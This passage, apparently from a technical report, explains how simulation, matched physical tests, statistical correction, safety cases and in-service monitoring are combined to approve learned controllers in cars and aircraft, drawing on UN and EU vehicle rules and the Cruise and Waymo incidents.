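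Suppose the real margin across all cut-ins averages 10 m, with a standard deviation of 3 m. The simulator adds an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 m, and both are normally distributed. The errors then average out over randomly chosen runs. But among runs with a simulated margin of exactly zero, the real margin averages 2 m, and only about 7% would end in a real crash. Among runs with a simulated margin of −3 m, 62% would. A developer should therefore repeat some of the failures on a track before retraining the network to avoid them, and should be most suspicious of the narrowest ones.

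Choosing a network by its simulated score has the same problem. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulator and robot can make it hard to turn a better simulated score into better real performance. Its tests use many automatically generated scenes, which makes it harder for a developer to tune a network to the quirks of a single scene.

Simulator errors that hide real failures are more dangerous than those that produce false ones. If the simulated tyres have too much grip, some crashes that would happen on the road never happen in simulation, and no search in that simulator will find them.

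### Matched runs

To validate a simulator, engineers run the same controller from the same starting state in simulation and on the physical system, then compare the results. To match the starting states, *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) overlaid each simulated starting state on the robot's live camera picture, and a person moved the real objects until they matched the overlay.

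Engineers can compare a simulated run with the matching physical run by whether each passed or failed, and by how each unfolded. The second comparison can expose errors that cancel out in the final result. For example, suppose a real car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², while its simulated version takes 0.8 seconds and brakes at 7.32 m/s². From 20 m/s, both stop in about 43 metres, so a pass mark based on stopping distance would not reveal that the simulation has both the response time and the braking wrong.

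| Speed | Real stopping distance | Simulated stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 13.3 m | 14.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 43.3 m | 43.3 m |
| 30 m/s | 90.0 m | 85.5 m |

At 20 m/s, the simulated and real cars have the same outcome. At 30 m/s, with 88 m of room, the simulated car stops but the real one hits the lorry at 4.9 m/s. Comparing when each car's brakes came on would have exposed the mismatch at 20 m/s.

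*X2Real* reports something similar with a real robot. Simulated and physical success rates agreed well on general tasks, even though the controller often needed several attempts in simulation to pick up a bowl and a spoon, while the physical robot succeeded at the first try. On tasks that needed precision, such as putting glasses on a shelf, the controller could not recover by retrying in simulation, and the simulated results got worse.

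Engineers therefore have to specify the range of speeds, surfaces and manoeuvres within which they checked the simulator. For the car above, matched runs at 20 m/s alone would not justify using the simulator at 30 m/s.

### Average, ranking and individual failures

A simulator can be accurate in some respects but not others. In this invented example, two networks each make 100 approaches on a track, and three simulators repeat all 200 approaches.

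| | Network A fails | Network B fails | Track failures reproduced in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track | 10 | 20 | |
| Simulator 1 | 10 | 20 | 5 of 30 |
| Simulator 2 | 30 | 40 | 30 of 30 |
| Simulator 3 | 16 | 14 | 24 of 30 |

Simulator 1 gives both failure rates correctly, but its failures match real ones no more often than expected by chance. A regulator could use its totals, but a developer would learn almost nothing about real crashes from studying the simulated ones. Simulator 2 greatly overstates the failure rates, but it ranks the networks correctly and predicts every real failure, along with 40 false ones. Simulator 3 gives the correct total and reproduces most of the real failures, but it ranks the wrong network as safer.

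Most studies report the correlation between simulated and real performance across controllers, which stays high if the simulator is wrong by the same amount for all of them. Some also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how much the real performance of misranked controllers differs. For each controller, the researchers find the largest real performance gap between it and any controller that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then average these gaps. Simulator 3 ranks two networks in the wrong order, and their real success rates are 90% and 80%, so its MMRV is 0.10. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports both measures for six matched pairs of real and simulated scenes at two institutions.

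### What paired trials have found

Most of the evidence pairing simulated with physical results comes from robot arms on tabletop tasks. *X2Real* copied one physical test booth into simulation by hand, including the light sources. *DREAM* (2026) runs controllers in a reconstruction of the real scene, and *WorldComposer* (2026) uses "digital cousins", simulated scenes that resemble real ones without copying them exactly. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the simulator is a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each command. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares results from its simulated scenes with physical trials that others had already run, so the simulated and physical runs are not matched one to one.

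| Study | Physical side of the comparison | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| *X2Real*, September 2026 | One test booth | 0.96 for success on general tasks, 0.84 for the total score |
| *DREAM*, August 2026 | 3 controllers on 2 tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| *RoboWorld*, July 2026 | 8 controllers in RoboArena | 0.989 |
| *WorldComposer*, April 2026 | 4 controllers on 3 tasks | 0.91 |
| *MolmoSpaces*, February 2026 | 752 picking trials in RoboArena | 0.96 |

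The correlations are high, but a correlation across only a few controllers can be high by chance. If simulated and physical scores were unrelated, three controllers would give a correlation of 0.98 or more about 6% of the time. A correlation of 0.989 across eight controllers is much stronger evidence. *RoboWorld* found that the correlation rose with the number of trials. Repeating the RoboArena comparison took only 100 hours of computing on one type of graphics processor. *MolmoSpaces* had fewer physical trials for opening and closing things than for picking them up, and its correlations for opening and closing were positive but less certain.

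A high correlation is also easier to get when the controllers differ widely. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested four kinds of controller on four tasks, and included half-trained versions that any reasonable simulator should be able to distinguish from finished ones. The study used 20 starting states per task, drawn from the conditions in which its simulator had been trained, so the results don't show how the simulator handles new conditions. With only 20 trials, a robot that succeeds in 14 could have a true success rate anywhere from 46% to 88%.

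The simulators err in different directions. In *DREAM*, the ranking was perfect on both tasks, but simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low in five of six comparisons. Scores in *Interactive World Simulator* were slightly too high. Overestimation is worse for a certificate, even if the error is smaller, because it makes a controller look safer than it is.

Physical comparisons are small partly because they take a lot of work. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its rankings physically on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, because its scenes come from existing videos and are very hard to rebuild accurately in the real world. Two controllers succeeded both in simulation and on the physical robot, and one failed in both.

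These results provide little evidence about fast driving. The robot arms work at low energy, and when they fail they usually drop something or miss it. The J-turn study did involve a sliding car, but it had only two physical runs.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few physical ones

If a simulator has a consistent bias, engineers can measure the bias on a few matched runs and subtract it. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for doing this, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies it to robots. The tester draws $n+N$ cases at random from the conditions of use, simulates all of them, and picks $n$ at random to run physically as well. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if physical run $i$ fails and 0 if it passes, and let $f_i$ be the same for the simulated run. The estimated failure rate is

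$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the simulated failure rate, and the second is the average error of the simulator on the matched runs. Suppose 8% of 10,000 simulated approaches fail, and 100 matched approaches turn out like this:

| | Fails in simulation | Passes in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on the track | 6 | 4 |
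| Passes on the track | 1 | 89 |

Ten of the 100 matched approaches fail on the track and seven fail in simulation, so the correction is +3 points and the estimate is 8% + 3% = 11%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The track runs alone would have given 10% with a standard error of 3.0 points, and matching the precision of the combined estimate would take about 180 of them.

The method gains nothing if the simulator fails in different runs from the real car. With the same failure rates but no relation between the two columns, the standard error grows to 3.9 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulator. Statisticians avoid this loss by multiplying every $f$ by a weight $\lambda$, which turns the simulated result into what they call a control variate. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the best weight and the resulting variance are

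$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between physical and simulated results in individual runs. If $\rho$ is zero, so is the weight, and the estimate falls back on the physical runs.

| Correlation between individual runs | Physical runs that 100 matched runs are worth |
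|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

A developer has to measure $\rho$ on matched runs of the controller under test. The published correlations are the wrong values to look up in this table because they compare the average scores of different controllers. Simulator 1 in the earlier example had perfect averages but no correlation between individual runs.

The correction also helps little with very rare failures. Suppose the simulator predicts one crash in 10,000 approaches and all 100 matched runs pass in both settings. The formula returns one in 10,000 with a tiny standard error. But by the rule of three, the car could still crash in up to 3% of the approaches that the simulator passes. Showing that this share is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 matched runs without a disagreement.

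The physical runs also have to be a random sample. If the tester leaves out the dangerous cases to protect the car, the correction measures the simulator's error only in the easy ones. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) samples its physical runs at random and builds its simulated scenes with Gaussian splatting, a way of reconstructing a scene from photographs. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a different method to reduce the number of physical trials. Within a limit of 100 trials, it picks the camera positions, table heights and object positions expected to be most informative, and fits a model to the results. These trials are not random, so the formula above would not be valid for them.

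### What vehicle rules require of a simulator

Regulation No. 171, the UN rule for driver assistance systems, has an annex on when an authority can trust simulated evidence. UNECE asks the manufacturer to describe the whole chain of simulation tools, state its assumptions and limits, and list the scenarios used to validate it. The manufacturer should check the sensor and vehicle models, find out which inputs affect the results most, estimate the uncertainty of the final results, and add a safety margin to match. If the simulator can overstate the remaining gap by 3 m, a simulated stop with 2 m to spare should not count as a pass. The manufacturer should also keep every version of the tools that produced evidence for certification.

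The annex is weaker than this list suggests, because almost all of it uses "should" or "it is recommended". It sets no minimum agreement between simulated and physical results, so the manufacturer chooses the tolerance and justifies it. The assessor can audit the documents, test the complete simulator and ask for tests to be repeated if the simulated results differ too much from physical ones. However, UNECE advises the assessor not to overrule the manufacturer's judgement of its own team's expertise.

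EU law has its own criteria for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) explains that these systems are too complex to approve on tests alone, so authorities also need the manufacturer's evidence, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains", and criteria for judging it.

The UN's new global rules for automated driving require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to *ADS* (2026), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The requirement comes from an amendment of 10 June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as part of the text of the global technical regulation that governments voted on that month. The companion UN Regulation No. 185 is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July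 2026, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

A documented scope also restricts the authority's own checks. A European Commission note from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says that an authority may confirm a manufacturer's claims with simulated tests, but expects those tests to stay within what the toolchain can do. Outside that scope, the authority needs physical evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or additional tests. It is unclear how strict they will be, since the rules let them judge whether a simulator is suitable.

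### What only physical tests can show

A simulator can vary only what its model contains. If the brake model omits temperature, no number of simulated stops will show that hot brakes lose force, but ten hard stops in a row on a track may. A track run also includes every delay between the camera lens and the brake pads, even those nobody thought to measure.

Road tests show what ordinary traffic does and how often the car meets conditions missing from the simulator. Under Regulation No. 171, the authority chooses the route and time of day, and must include conditions near the system's limits, such as changes in visibility. But UNECE excludes safety-critical and failure-related scenarios from public-road assessments because they would endanger other people. If a relevant type of scenario does not come up during the drive, the manufacturer supplies evidence from its own tests, which may be simulated.

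Engineers can test some dangerous encounters by driving a real car on a track among simulated vehicles, as Feng and colleagues did with their Lincoln. The test then includes real tyres, brakes and delays, but a model still determines how the other drivers behave.

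## How approval rules combine proofs, tests and monitoring

The maker of the braking car now has a proof that assumes a friction value, along with results from a few hundred track runs and millions of simulated approaches. It may also have a monitor that can override the network. An approval authority has to make one decision based on all of this. The newest rules for road vehicles require the manufacturer to assemble the evidence into an argument, which the authority then judges. Critics would prefer measurable requirements that an outsider can check.

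### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on vehicle rules, voted for two versions of the same rules on automated driving. Both versions cover systems that do all of the driving, including those that may ask a person to take over.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 was established by a vote under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada, but it doesn't bind any manufacturer by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and a country that finds it cannot do so gives its reasons in writing.

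UN Regulation No. 185 is still a draft under a 1958 agreement whose parties accept each other's approvals. It was expected to take effect about a month after the vote, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, but a UN official quoted in The Korea Herald expected January 2027. The United Nations notice to governments supports the later date, because the objection period ends in late January 2027. The regulation will enter into force on the day of its adoption unless at least 13 of the 62 parties object. If fewer object, it will apply to all parties except those that object or give notice that they won't apply it yet.

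The rules have four main parts:

| Part | What the manufacturer provides | What the authority or its assessor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Policies, training and responsibilities for the whole life of the system | Whether the processes exist and engineers follow them |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Whether the evidence supports the claims |
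| Tests | Results from simulation, tracks and public roads | Whether the three together cover enough of the ODD |
| In-service monitoring | Prompt reports of serious events and periodic reports of trends | Whether the original claims still hold |

The law firm Sidley calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

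This approach suits the braking car because a safety case can include evidence that a track test can't take into account. The manufacturer can submit the proof that full braking always recovers the car, measurements showing that the brakes perform as the proof assumes, and an argument about how often the road will be too slippery.

The rules do not specify how much ODD coverage is enough. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the relevant paragraphs in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The manufacturer must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", so it chooses both the measure and the target. In the earlier scenario with ten parameters, a manufacturer could report 100% coverage after ten runs by counting single values, or 1% after 100 million runs by counting combinations. An assessor who looked only at the percentages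 would prefer the ten runs, which are far weaker evidence. Foretellix also concludes that miles driven do not count as evidence, but this goes too far because road tests are one of the three required sources.

A guidance document should help with such judgements. Its drafters submitted a version on 13 November 2026 that covers the structure of a safety case, test environments and evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date, so No. 185 could apply for several weeks before its guidance is final.

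The wording of the guidance will affect how demanding the audits are. One proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, removes a sentence about "effective communication channels" and refers instead to the existence of such channels. An auditor can check that a channel exists more easily than that it is effective, but a manufacturer can have a channel that nobody uses.

### A competent and careful driver

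The general standard requires an automated system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Regulation No. 157, which covers lane keeping, expresses this standard as a formula applied to each cut-in. The new rules cover every kind of road and vehicle and have no equivalent formula.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for applying the standard. Under the proposal, the driver is a general comparator, and manufacturers are asked to explain how they use it. They may compare the system with a model of a reference driver, check whether it behaves as a careful driver would, or combine approaches. No approach is presumed to be better.

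The choice of comparison can decide whether a system passes. Suppose drivers in a city crash 10 times per million hours on average, but those who are sober, attentive and within the speed limit crash only twice. A network that crashes 4 times per million hours is safer than the average driver but crashes twice as often as the careful ones. Suppose the developer then reduces its rate to 1, and every remaining crash is with a lorry reversing slowly out of a driveway. The network beats the careful drivers overall, but it keeps having a crash that any of them would avoid. It would pass a comparison of crash rates but probably fail a comparison of behaviour.

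The rules still contain some numbers, mostly for narrower matters. A May 2026 amendment to the global regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table about fallback, the manoeuvre a system uses to end a drive it cannot continue. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 m/s takes 7.5 seconds and 112.5 m to stop. The amendment also specifies that the stored images run from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after.

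The draft also contained an absolute requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), in comments to NHTSA, called this unachievable because sensors can be blocked and other road users behave unpredictably. Compliance depends largely on what counts as causing a collision. If a driver cuts in too late for any car to stop, the automated car hits the other vehicle without having caused the collision, but someone has to decide after each crash whether the automated car caused it.

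### The European regulation

Regulation 2022/1426, the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, also combines tests with a safety management system, the manufacturer's documents and in-service reports. Unlike the UN rules, it gives manufacturers and authorities a set of parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios, so two assessors at least start from the same situations.

The version amended in March 2026 has definitions closer to those in the UN framework and covers more vehicles. For example, it defines automated valet parking by the parking function within its operational design domain, whether or not the car relies on sensors in the building.

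Unlike the UN rules, the 2022 text also includes an indicative numerical target for bringing a system to market. Its note on acceptance criteria gives this as one death per 10 million hours of operation. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is still reasonable. Showing this rate from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, so the target is useful mainly for dividing up the risk. For example, a manufacturer can allot half of the permitted risk to slippery roads and a tenth to sensor faults, and support each part with different evidence.

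### A claim about a runway

Aviation authorities have not yet approved a learned controller whose failure would be catastrophic. EASA's 2024 concept paper sets out a W-shaped process for developing learned systems. Designers state the requirements and operating conditions, show that the training data represent those conditions, train the network and verify it. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its outputs. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not yet more autonomous ones. In November 2025 EASA published a first proposal to turn this guidance into formal specifications.

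The table uses the three-camera runway system from Paul and colleagues' FAA-sponsored study to show how a claim breaks down into parts. The claim is that a wrong steering correction will not take the aircraft off the runway. The last column lists evidence that could support each part.

| Level | Requirement | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | No wrong correction leads to a runway departure | Hazard analysis and simulated landings |
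| Flight management system | Announce a failure when the three corrections disagree for ten consecutive cycles | Conventional software verification, line by line |
| Network | Give accurate corrections in the agreed conditions | Tests on new images and local robustness proofs |
| Input filter | Discard images unlike the training data | Tests with tilted, noisy and recalibrated cameras |
| Operating conditions | Include everything foreseeable | Expert review, then records from service |

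Much of the safety argument depends on the second row, because engineers can verify it with established methods. If the system runs ten cycles a second, the alarm comes one second after the corrections start to disagree. An aircraft rolling at 70 m/s and pointing 2 degrees off the centre line moves 2.4 m sideways in that second. The safety case has to show that the pilot or a backup can still recover from there.

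Comparing the corrections also reveals errors only when they differ, so three similar wrong corrections would not trigger the alarm. Suppose each correction is wrong on one landing in 10,000. If the errors are independent, all three are wrong together on one landing in a trillion. But if one error in 100 is shared by all three, for instance because low sun on a wet runway affects every camera, they are all wrong together on one landing in a million. The claim then depends mostly on how similar the failures are, and networks trained on the same images are likely to share some weaknesses.

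In a separate analysis of centreline tracking published in 2023, Corina Păsăreanu, of NASA's Ames Research Center and Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues studied how errors in single images affect the path of a taxiing aircraft. A network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. The researchers could not verify the camera and network together, so they replaced both with a table giving the probability of each estimate for each true position, measured on test images. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculated the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway.

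A simplified version shows why this step matters. Suppose a centred aircraft drifts off centre in 2% of time steps. Once off centre, it returns in 95% of time steps, and in the other 5% the network misreads the image and steers it off the taxiway. A tester who measures only the network's accuracy on off-centre images gets 95%, but over 100 time steps the aircraft has about a 9% chance of leaving the taxiway.

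The researchers also found that checking the network while it ran could improve the safety of the whole system. But the calculation assumes that each error depends only on the aircraft's position at that moment. A long shadow beside the centre line could cause errors in twenty successive images, which the calculation would treat as unrelated. An assessor should ask for test images in sequence as well as an average error rate.

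### Judging an argument or running a test

The rules for cars and aircraft both leave important decisions to the assessor. Two organisations that rarely agree about car safety have criticised this from opposing positions.

Consumer Reports (2026) supports safety cases but fears that they could become "unreviewed self-attestations" in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It wants independent assessment before deployment, and wants cars to keep meeting the ordinary federal standards regardless of their safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that regulating a manufacturer's processes sets no minimum level of safety, and that it relies on subjective judgement even when a third party does the reviewing.

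They do agree that "competent and careful" needs measurable criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants scenario-based performance metrics, and it supported adoption of the global regulation despite its objections. But it does not accept every numerical standard, and it sued over the no-contact standard.

The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2006 supports the concern about skill. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case shortly before, with an independent adviser involved. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the manufacturer had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, but concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented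 the accident. No fixed test in use would have done that, because the danger came from fuel pipes lying next to a hot air duct.

Fixed tests have another weakness besides rehearsal and narrow conditions. A tester who can run only a few tests usually picks hard ones, assuming that a controller that passes them will also pass easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that this assumption doesn't hold for automated driving, where a system may pass a critical test and fail a less critical one. For example, the braking network might brake at once for a lorry that appears 70 m ahead but brake late for one it has detected from 150 m.

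Safety cases are also hard to compare. Suppose one manufacturer bases its safety case on a runtime monitor and another on a billion simulated miles. An authority can accept both, but a buyer cannot tell which car is safer, and neither can an authority in another country that has to recognise the approval. This matters more under the 1958 agreement than within a single country, because a car approved by the least demanding authority can be sold in every other country that applies the regulation.

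A common set of tests inside the safety case would reduce this problem. Every manufacturer would run the same few hundred approaches and cut-ins, and failing them would end the application. A manufacturer that passed would still have to make the rest of its safety case. The European scenario parameters are a partial step towards this, and in September 2026 the UN working party set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios. The US has not decided which approach to take. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and verification.

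### Checking the argument after approval

A safety case contains estimates that can be confirmed only once the car is in use on the road. Suppose the manufacturer of the braking car sets a limit in its safety case of one death per 10 million hours. A proof covers every road with friction of at least 0.6. The manufacturer estimates that the car will need to brake hard on a more slippery road once in 100,000 hours, and that one in 200 of those stops will be fatal. These estimates give a rate of one death per 20 million hours, which is half the limit.

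The cars can record every hard stop in which they slow less than the proof assumes. If 1,000 cars each drive 10 hours a day, they drive 300,000 hours in a month, and the engineers expect three such stops. If they find 15, the estimated death rate rises to one per 4 million hours, two and a half times the limit. The proof is still correct and the track results have not changed, but the safety case no longer holds. The engineers learn this after a month, whereas the first death would occur after about 13 months on average.

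Events that come before crashes are therefore valuable if they predict crashes. The European Commission tested several possible predictors on recordings from SHRP2, a study of human drivers, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. However, a network may give less warning before a crash than a human driver. If it doesn't recognise overturned trailers, it can drive for years without a near miss and then hit one at full speed.

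In the United States, a NHTSA order already requires companies to report specified crashes involving automated or driver assistance systems within five days, and other crashes of automated vehicles monthly. Consumer Reports wants companies to report miles driven as well, since ten crashes in one million miles is a much higher rate than ten in 100 million. The Alliance worries that the UN rules could lead to reports of trivial events, such as an injury for which somebody bought a bandage.

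A crash involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows the uses and limits of such reports. California had allowed Cruise to carry paying passengers without a driver. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull out of traffic, as it usually would, and dragged her about 20 feet.

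California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, and in November the company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. Its recall report estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would have happened once in 10 to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. Even with no such crashes over that distance, Cruise could only have shown that the rate was below one in 1.7 million miles, so even a careful analysis of the mileage would not have revealed the fault. A hazard analysis could have revealed it if someone had asked when pulling over would be unsafe.

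The monitoring also depended on Cruise being candid. Its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting.

The draft of the new global rules requires a car to stay where it is after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. The Alliance asked how this would work where help takes a long time to arrive. In April 2026, the standards organisation SAE pointed out, in a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that the rules do not require a report when a fallback ends with the car stopped in an unsafe place. The Cruise crash would have been reportable anyway because of the injury, but a manufacturer's cars could make many unsafe stops before one hurt somebody.

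Cruise's engineers could trace the error to the part of the software that detected collisions. When a single network turns camera images into commands, there may be no such part to examine. In October 2026, Japan raised this problem and the difficulty of reproducing a network's decisions. It proposed that the UN group identify the problems before considering special requirements.

A recall does not prove that the repair works. In 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's driverless cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December, but the cameras recorded more violations after the update. The school district could therefore check the repair without relying on Waymo's data.
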